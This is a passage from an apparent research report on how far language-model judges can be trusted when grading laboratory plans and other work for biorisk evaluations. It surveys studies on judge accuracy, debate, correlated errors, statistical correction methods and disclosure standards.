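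Three answers to one examination question are very little evidence, and GPT-4o was already an old model. It's also unclear how much the judge used the correct analysis, because the paper's step-by-step account of the grading mentions the criteria and the answers but not the analysis. If the judge didn't use it, the result is what one would expect from the finance study.

Other legal tests show much better agreement. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of the field, lists one on American legal research in which attorneys wrote yes-or-no rubric items. Judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, and the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. An attorney who writes "the answer cites this particular statute" has already worked out which law applies. The Polish criteria asked whether the model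 had used the necessary and applicable laws, so the judge had to work out which laws those were.

A detailed rubric doesn't always close the gap between a language-model judge and experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a rubric raised the judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63. Human graders who applied the rubric reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert. Evidently, they either relied on something the rubric didn't state or applied it more carefully.

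Judges can also identify a fault without weighting it correctly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar examination question that never cited the decisive provision. All three judges, including GPT-5.4 Pro, identified the missing citation and gave the answer 5.5 or 6. One examiner gave it 1 because of the omission, but the other two gave it 7 and 8. The judges' scores were therefore close to the examiners' average, which was far too high if the strict examiner was right.

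### Weak judges of stronger models

Judges grade work beyond their ability much better when they have something to check it against. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In a second version, the stronger model also played a critic who could agree or disagree with the answer. A program held the correct answers.

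The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro F1 across correct and incorrect answers.

| Author and critic | Judge | Author's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
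| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly classified 76% to 91% of the answers. If they had approved every answer, their accuracy would have been no higher than their solve rate, so they were catching a good share of the errors.

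The most striking case is Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight. With the critic's help, its verdicts were about as accurate as those of the critic, a much stronger model. ARC puzzles suit this kind of help because each one comes with solved examples, and the judge can check any claim by the critic that the author's rule fails on one of them.

The critic made no significant difference to the last two pairs. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B checked the work itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. An evaluator who adds a critic should find out whether the judge still does its own checking.

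Debate is less useful when the judge can't check the debaters' claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and judges chose the one they thought was true before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not quite a significant change), and fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

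Human judges without expertise improved from 41% to 58% accuracy with debate. The main conclusion that people correct their judgments through debate is fair, but the judges still weren't reliable, since guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers had also recruited about half of them because they held a false belief about the topic.

A laboratory plan probably falls between the tasks in these two studies. A critic can point out that step 9 needs a solution that step 3 has used up, and a judge can check that by reading the plan. But if a critic says that an enzyme won't survive a certain temperature, the judge needs to know that already or look it up. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with experimental design, but they tested it only on code and puzzles.

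The PentestJudge study also concluded that weaker, cheaper models can judge the work of stronger agents, but it used only three trajectories. If a judge's F1 typically varies by 0.1 between trajectories, the 95% interval around Kimi K2's F1 of 0.79 would be about ±0.25, a range that includes the scores of six of the seven judges in the table of PentestJudge results.

A low price also doesn't show that a judge couldn't have done the work itself. The claim that a judge can grade work beyond its own knowledge is plausible for checkpoints, where it fits the results on code and puzzles, but there is much less evidence that it holds for stealth.

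### What proof grading adds

Mathematical proofs are a natural test of judging without an answer key, because experts have graded many of them and most of what a judge needs is on the page. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader marked 840 solutions that 14 models wrote to olympiad-style problems. Its average grade for each model correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal versions of a model under development, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. These correlations again compare average grades, and the paper recommends that people check individual grades.

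Errors on individual proofs are larger. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofGrader, which was off by an average of 0.926 points on a scale from 0 to 7. That is a normalised error of 0.13, close to GPT-4.1's 0.12 on RAND's biology answers. ProofGrader was still useful for choosing between proofs. When it picked the best of 16 attempts at each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for choices based on human grades and 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail judge.

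ProofGrader had reference solutions and marking schemes, so its accuracy doesn't show what a judge can do without them. *RefGrader* (2025) tested a judge that graded each proof in one pass, seeing only the problem and the proof. This judge tended to give too many points to bad and partly correct proofs. A procedure that used reference solutions did substantially better.

Methods have improved since then. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested judges on expert-graded solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their method had a grading error 14% lower than ProofGrader's. But none of these figures separates problems the judge could have solved from problems it couldn't, so they are weaker evidence than the puzzle results on whether a judge can grade answers to problems it couldn't solve.

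Judges can also be too strict. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a language model often identified students' mistakes correctly but penalised them more than the teaching assistants did. It also took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. On the quality of solutions, it agreed with graduate assistants 67% of the time, compared with 87% agreement between graduate and undergraduate assistants. A judge of laboratory plans could similarly mark down a plan for leaving out steps that any trained biologist would take anyway.

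Human graders in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could skip a proof if they lacked the expertise to grade it or found it too convoluted, and they marked fewer than 3% of the graded proofs as uncertain. Evaluators could give a language-model judge the same option, but it would help only if the judge could detect when it lacked the expertise to grade.

### When the judge shares the author's mistake

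Suppose a model writes a pasta recipe that halves the cooking time, on the false premise that salted water boils much hotter. A normal amount of salt raises the boiling point by only a fraction of a degree, so the pasta comes out hard. A judge that makes the same mistake will approve the shorter time and may even praise it, while a judge with no information about salt's effect might question it.

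Researchers say two models have *correlated errors* when they are wrong on the same items more often than chance would explain, or give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer, are built on the same architecture, or are individually more accurate. Choosing more accurate judges for a panel may therefore make their errors more alike.

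Adding judges helps much less when their errors are correlated. If $k$ judges have errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors correlate at $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, seven are equivalent to 1.75, and no number is equivalent to more than two. If all the judges are wrong about a step in the same way, these figures are too high, because the correlation on that step is 1.

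*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language-model judges with a cheaper type of judge, called a decision model, on tasks with rubrics. On health questions where the decision model was wrong, the language models repeated its verdict 56% of the time, compared with 28% if their errors had been independent. The overlap was greatest on confident errors, where a second opinion would have been most valuable. Across the tests, the median verdict of the three language models repeated 82 of 84 such errors by one decision model.

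Some of those errors may be mistakes in the human labels. When four judges of different kinds confidently agree on a verdict that differs from the human label, the label is sometimes wrong. But an evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the judges are right or have all made the same mistake.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges in their debate experiments, instructing some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Going from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. When all three judges on a panel were copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their view during discussion in 26% of cases, compared with 18% for those who were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and in diverse panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Mixing models therefore seems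 more useful than adding judges, although assigned beliefs may be easier or harder to change than real ones.

Evaluators can detect some errors without an expert by looking for contradictions in a judge's answers. If a judge rates a step as workable in one answer and unworkable in another, one of the answers must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check fails when models share an error consistently, because their answers then contain no contradiction. The judge in the pasta example could answer every question about salted water consistently and still be wrong.

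### Who supplies the reference when plans surpass experts?

Evaluators have so far relied on experts to write rubrics and references and to correct the judge. This work becomes harder for experts when the plans are better than most of them could write. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult tasks from eight benchmarks, with or without access to language models. Access raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

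Experts took four of the benchmarks without language models, and the novices with models outscored them on three, including practical virology problems (0.28 to 0.22) and a test about human pathogens (0.41 to 0.31). The experts outscored the novices in molecular biology, 0.33 to 0.25, but the best model working alone scored 0.49. These models were from 2025, and current ones are stronger.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and they had to pick the correct options, not write a plan. The study also covered only digital tasks. On a long virology design task, novices with models did no better than novices without them (0.53 against 0.58), possibly because everyone had received the key research paper. So the study doesn't show that a novice with a model can write a better laboratory plan than a biologist.

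Every question also came with an answer key, so somebody knew the answers. Doing better than a typical expert does in half an hour doesn't mean knowing more than all experts. For a while, evaluators can probably get good references by giving experts more time, dividing a plan among specialists, and having experts check a reference drafted by a model instead of writing one. The finance study suggests that checked references work nearly as well as those experts write themselves.

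Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models' work reliably. An expert who can't produce or check a plan may, like a judge with the same limits, give it too much credit for sounding right. If that expert's score is the reference score, high agreement would show only that the judge and the expert found the same plans convincing.

A stronger judge can't fully replace the experts' work either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines methods that combine many judge scores with a small number of correct labels to remove the judge's bias. Guessed labels can't serve this purpose. The paper proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such method can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 200 expert grades without a judge would still need at least 100 with such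 a judge, and the savings in practice were smaller.

### An experiment with real outcomes

The way out of relying on opinion is to find out whether the plans work. Evaluators can't do that with hazardous plans, but they can with harmless procedures that pose similar problems for a judge, such as measuring lactase activity, growing baker's yeast or purifying a food dye. No public study appears to have compared judges' scores with the results of such trials while also measuring whether each judge could do the task itself. One could work like this:

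1. Researchers choose 40 harmless laboratory tasks, each with a measurable definition of success, and collect five plans for each from models and people of varying ability. Some plans should take routes that aren't in the literature.
2. Six or so judges, from small older models to the strongest available, each write their own plan for every task. They also answer factual questions about the critical steps in the plans they will grade.
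3. Each judge estimates the chance that each of the 200 plans will work, once with a reference and once without. Biologists do the same independently. Everyone records their estimates before any laboratory work begins.
4. Technicians who don't know the authors or the estimates carry out every plan exactly as written, including the judges' own. They repeat each one and run a procedure known to work alongside it, so that a bad batch of enzyme doesn't count against the plan.

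The trials of the judges' own plans show what each judge could produce, and the factual questions help show what it could check. Researchers could then measure how often each judge gave a working plan a higher estimate than a failed plan for the same task. If a judge did this nearly as well on tasks where its own plan had failed as on tasks where it had worked, then checking laboratory plans would be easier than producing them. If it did well only where it knew the critical facts, evaluators would need to supply those facts. If it did no better than chance without a reference, its scores for plans beyond its ability would be of little use.

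The biologists' estimates would also be checked against the outcomes. A judge might agree closely with the biologists while both predicted the outcomes badly, and none of the comparisons with expert scores could have revealed this. Or a strong judge might predict better than the biologists, and the usual studies would count its better predictions as errors.

Two hundred plans would be enough to detect large effects but not small ones. If 60 of them were for tasks that a judge couldn't do, and it correctly predicted the outcomes of 80% of those plans, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 90% if the outcomes were independent. The actual interval would be somewhat wider because plans for the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

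## How can a judge be tested and its scores corrected?

Evaluators have no real outcomes for hazardous plans, so they have to test a judge against experts. They can have experts grade a sample of the plans, measure how the judge's scores differ from the experts', and use the differences to correct the judge's scores on the remaining plans. How reliable the correction is depends mostly on how they chose the sample.

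### Designing the test

Before collecting grades, evaluators should decide how large an error must be to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest setting a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The judge and the experts count as equivalent only if the whole uncertainty interval for their difference falls inside this region. For example, if earlier models scored about 10 points below a danger threshold, the region might run from −5 to +5 points.

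The test itself could then have seven steps:

1. Choose plans from every level of severity, including the rare ones that look most dangerous. A sample of mostly harmless plans won't expose a judge that fails only on dangerous ones. Evaluators who oversample the rare levels have to weight them back down when they calculate an average.
2. Include plans from models at least as strong as those the judge will grade. This exposes a judge that notices missing steps but not wrong ones, which RAND's test on answers from Mistral-7B could easily have missed.
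3. Hide each plan's author and the judge's score from the experts, as Jin and colleagues did. Blinding exposes errors that they might let pass after seeing a plausible score.
4. Have at least two experts grade every plan independently. With one expert, a judge that shares that person's habits looks accurate. With two, evaluators can also see how much of the disagreement comes from the experts.
5. Plant mistakes in copies of some plans, and have an expert confirm that each mistake is fatal. This exposes a judge that rewards complete-looking plans without checking whether they work. Sound plans in the same batch expose a judge that objects to everything.
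6. Include pairs of plans that match in length but differ in quality. A judge that relies on length can't tell them apart. Padded copies of the same plan then show whether it also pays for extra words.
7. Report the offset, the average error and the rank correlation at each level of severity as well as overall. This exposes errors that cancel out in the overall average.

The number of plans needed depends on how much the judge's errors vary. On FUSE's harm answers, the differences between judge and experts had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, estimating the average offset to within about 4.4 points takes 50 plans, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 250. If evaluators divide 50 plans among three levels of severity, the offset at each level is uncertain by about 8 points.

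A judge's test results apply only to the version of the judge, the prompt and the kind of plan tested. GPT-4o mini favoured answers from GPT models, so evaluators who want to rank models need some expert grades for each model.

### Subtracting the offset

The simplest correction is to subtract the average offset from every score. This works if the judge's scores are too high by about the same amount everywhere, but when FUSE's judge scored harm, its median offset was about 32 points for safe answers and 2 for unsafe ones.

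Subtracting the average offset of 18.4 from the judge's scores would leave a typical safe answer 13 points too high and a typical unsafe one 16 points too low. An unsafe answer that the experts scored 70 and the judge scored 72 would drop to 54. Grouping answers by the experts' verdicts exaggerates this contrast somewhat, but a flat subtraction could still hide some of the most dangerous answers.

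### Recalibrating with a curve

*Isotonic recalibration* replaces the single offset with a curve that converts each judge score into an estimated expert score. The curve never falls, so recalibration can give two plans equal scores but never reverses their order.

To fit the curve, evaluators sort the plans by the judge's score and look at the experts' scores in that order. Wherever the experts' scores fall, the method averages neighbouring scores until the sequence no longer does. Here is how that works for four bread recipes:

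| Judge's score | Bakers' score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 55 | 45 | 40 |
| 70 | 35 | 40 |
| 85 | 80 | 80 |

The correction is 20 points at the bottom of the scale, 30 at a score of 70 and 5 at the top. But the curve gives the same corrected score to any two recipes that the judge scored the same, however different they are. With few expert grades, it can also reflect chance patterns in the sample, so evaluators should check it on plans they didn't use to fit it.

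Jin and colleagues used this method on FUSE's harm scores. The 12 models' average scores had ranged from 69.3 to 78.0. They fell to between 51.5 and 56.1, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrank from 8.6 points to 4.6. The new ranking of the models correlated with the old one at 0.92.

The curve changed the ranking because it preserves the order of single scores but not necessarily the order of averages. Suppose the judge gives one model's two recipes 40 and 85, and gives both of another model's recipes 70. The second model has the higher average, 70 against 62.5. After recalibration by the table above, the first model has the higher average, 50 against 40.

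The recalibrated FUSE scores are probably closer to the experts' scale than the originals, but their decimal places overstate how reliable they are. The judge's average was 60.4 on the 50 answers that experts graded and at least 69 on every model's full set. That gap is much too large to be chance, so the judge rated the expert-graded answers as milder than the answers whose scores Jin and colleagues wanted to correct. The curve therefore rests on relatively few answers at the higher scores, where it mattered most.

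### Combining many judge scores with a few expert scores

Evaluators who need only an average score can use *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge.

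The judge scores $N$ plans, and experts score a random sample of $n$ plans that the judge also scores. If $j$ is a judge's score and $r$ a reference score, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (j_k - r_k)$$

The corrected estimate is the judge's average score minus its average offset from the experts' scores in a random sample of plans. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, this estimate is unbiased whatever the sizes of the judge-scored set and the expert-scored sample. The offset can differ between mild and severe plans, as long as the sample contains them in roughly the same proportions as the full set.

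The method also provides an interval. When the two sets of plans are separate, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_j^2}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $s_d$ that of the differences between judge and experts.

Suppose a judge averages 60 on 1,000 plans. On a random 50, it scores 18 points above the experts on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 16. The corrected average is 60 − 18 = 42. If the judge's own scores have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is

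$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{1000} + \frac{16^2}{50}} = \sqrt{0.2 + 5.1} \approx 2.3$$

and the 95% interval is roughly 37 to 47.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 expert-graded plans. Having the judge score another 10,000 plans would hardly narrow the interval, but having experts grade another 50 would narrow it to about ±3.3.

If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20, the judge's 1,000 scores save only about 25 expert grades here. The experts' 50 grades alone would give an interval of about ±5.5, and it would take about 75 to match the corrected estimate without the judge. A judge whose errors varied less would save more, but one whose errors varied as much as the experts' scores do would save nothing.

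For yes-or-no verdicts, evaluators can instead correct for the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge flags 20% of plans as dangerous, and expert grades show that it catches 80% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The true share of dangerous plans is then about (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides intervals for such corrected estimates and argues that they can remain valid when the mix of answers changes. That requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, which is doubtful if newer models make subtler mistakes.

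### Why a corrected average doesn't settle a single plan

If the judge gives one plan in the example a score of 60, subtracting the average offset gives 42, the same as the corrected average. But the judge's error on a single plan typically differs from that offset by 16 points, so the experts' score for that plan could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 73.

If the threshold for a dangerous plan is 50, there is about a 30% chance that the experts would score this plan above it, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that the true average of all the plans is above 50 is less than one in a thousand. The estimate of the average is more certain than the estimate for a single plan because errors on different plans mostly cancel out.

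Evaluators can at least attach an interval to each score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, which uses a judge's past errors to set intervals meant to contain the human score about 90% of the time. The study tested the method on summaries and reasoning tasks, and treats a wide interval as a warning sign. For the judge in the example, a typical 90% interval would extend about 26 points on either side of the corrected score, which is too wide to classify most plans.

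### Do more judges help?

Averaging several judges should reduce this scatter, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the harmless task of deciding how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct.

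On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel of nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

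The panel still beat its members' average accuracy of about 67.5% by more than four points. The best judge also varied across sets. Evaluators without expert grades can't tell which judge is best, so a panel protects them from picking a bad one. Once they have expert grades, they can probably do as well by using the best judge alone.

Judges can be wrong even when they all agree. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them. Ambiguous sentences may explain some of these errors.

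Polling one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The study also found that using judges from different model families didn't by itself make their errors independent when they shared a prompt.

### Sending uncertain plans to experts

Evaluators can also let the judge grade the easy plans and send the rest to experts, but it is hard to tell which plans are easy.

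In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade each school science answer ten times. If too few of the ten grades agreed, the system left the answer for a person to grade.

| | Answers graded, loose rule | Accuracy | Answers graded, strict rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 98.2% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

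With two categories, the published figures imply that the judge was right on about 52% of the answers that only the strict rule withheld. That is close to guessing, so the rule picked out answers that needed a human grader. With five categories, the judge was right on about 53% of the withheld answers and 64% of the rest. People would have had to grade nearly half the answers, and more than a third of the judge's remaining grades would still have been wrong.

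Asking a judge how confident it is may not help identify which of its scores need correcting. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about a die's bias, and 15 when it gave enough for almost perfect predictions. Choosing the low-confidence cases for correction did no better than choosing at random.

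Lail also separates two sources of uncertainty in a judge's scores. Asking experts helps when the judge cannot predict what they would say, but another opinion changes little when the judge predicts that they would disagree. On sentence pairs labelled by 100 people, a method that targeted the first source removed 83% more error than one that mixed the two, for the same number of labels. But simply choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well as the targeted method.

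For hazardous plans, this suggests asking experts first about facts the judge lacks, such as whether an enzyme survives a given temperature, and then about steps on which experts are known to differ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a cheaper stage for factual questions, in which an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and flags the case for a person only if it is still uncertain.

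None of these methods catches mistakes the judge makes confidently. Evaluators should therefore send experts a random sample of the plans the judge seems sure about, as well as plans near the threshold.

### Which mistake costs more?

Near a threshold, underrating a dangerous model might lead a company to release it without adequate safeguards. Overrating a harmless one might delay its release or restrict useful biology, and it uses up experts' time.

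Suppose underrating costs $C_u$ and overrating costs $C_o$. If the probability of real danger is $p$, treating the plan or model as dangerous is the cheaper choice on average when

$$p > \frac{C_o}{C_o + C_u}$$

If underrating a plan's danger is as bad as overrating it, evaluators should act when the plan is more likely than not to be dangerous. If underrating is 20 times as bad, they should act when the probability of danger reaches about 5%.

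With a threshold of 50 and the judge from the worked example, this means treating a single plan as dangerous if its corrected score is about 23 or higher. A model's average is known more precisely, so it would count as dangerous only at about 46 or higher, and the average of 42 would pass. Only about one in ten single plans would score low enough to pass without expert review.

The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* argues that in biorisk a false negative is vastly worse than a false positive, and that critics who want more certainty rarely consider the harm of waiting. That seems right for plans that could help start a pandemic. But overrating plans also has a downside, because an evaluation that flags every model can't show which ones need stronger safeguards. The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and evaluators should choose their own before they see the scores.

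A judge that overrates danger on average may not provide the right safety margin. FUSE's judge barely overrated the harm of unsafe answers, where the margin was needed.

### What the STREAM standard asks developers to disclose

Outsiders can weigh these risks only if developers publish how they tested the judge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Three of its 28 criteria concern grading by a model:

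| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Name the base model | Describe any fine-tuning or other changes |
| The process | Describe the rubric, the instructions and how the judge assessed answers | Give an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and say whether the score combines several runs |
| Validation | Say whether the developer checked the judge against experts, another judge or nothing, and give the number and qualifications of any experts | Give a measure of agreement, and say whether the check covered all the answers or some |

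The standard lists similar details to report for human graders, including whether grading was blinded, how many people graded each item and how closely they agreed.

STREAM's validation criterion is a useful start but a weak test. A developer that did no validation can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why, because STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. The criterion also accepts any suitable measure of agreement, including rank correlation. In STREAM's model answer, three microbiologists graded 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. FUSE's judge reached a similar correlation of 0.78 on defence, even though its scores were almost 24 points too high.

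In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the standard's criteria to assess three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Even counting criteria met only partly, for any one evaluation Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of the 23 applicable criteria, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

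Reed and colleagues used version 1, which was the latest at the time, and expected it to change as practices improved. No later version appears to be public as of December 2026. In a revision, developers could be asked to report the offset, its uncertainty, the results at each level of severity, and which models wrote the answers in the validation sample. A developer that had followed the seven steps above would already have all four.
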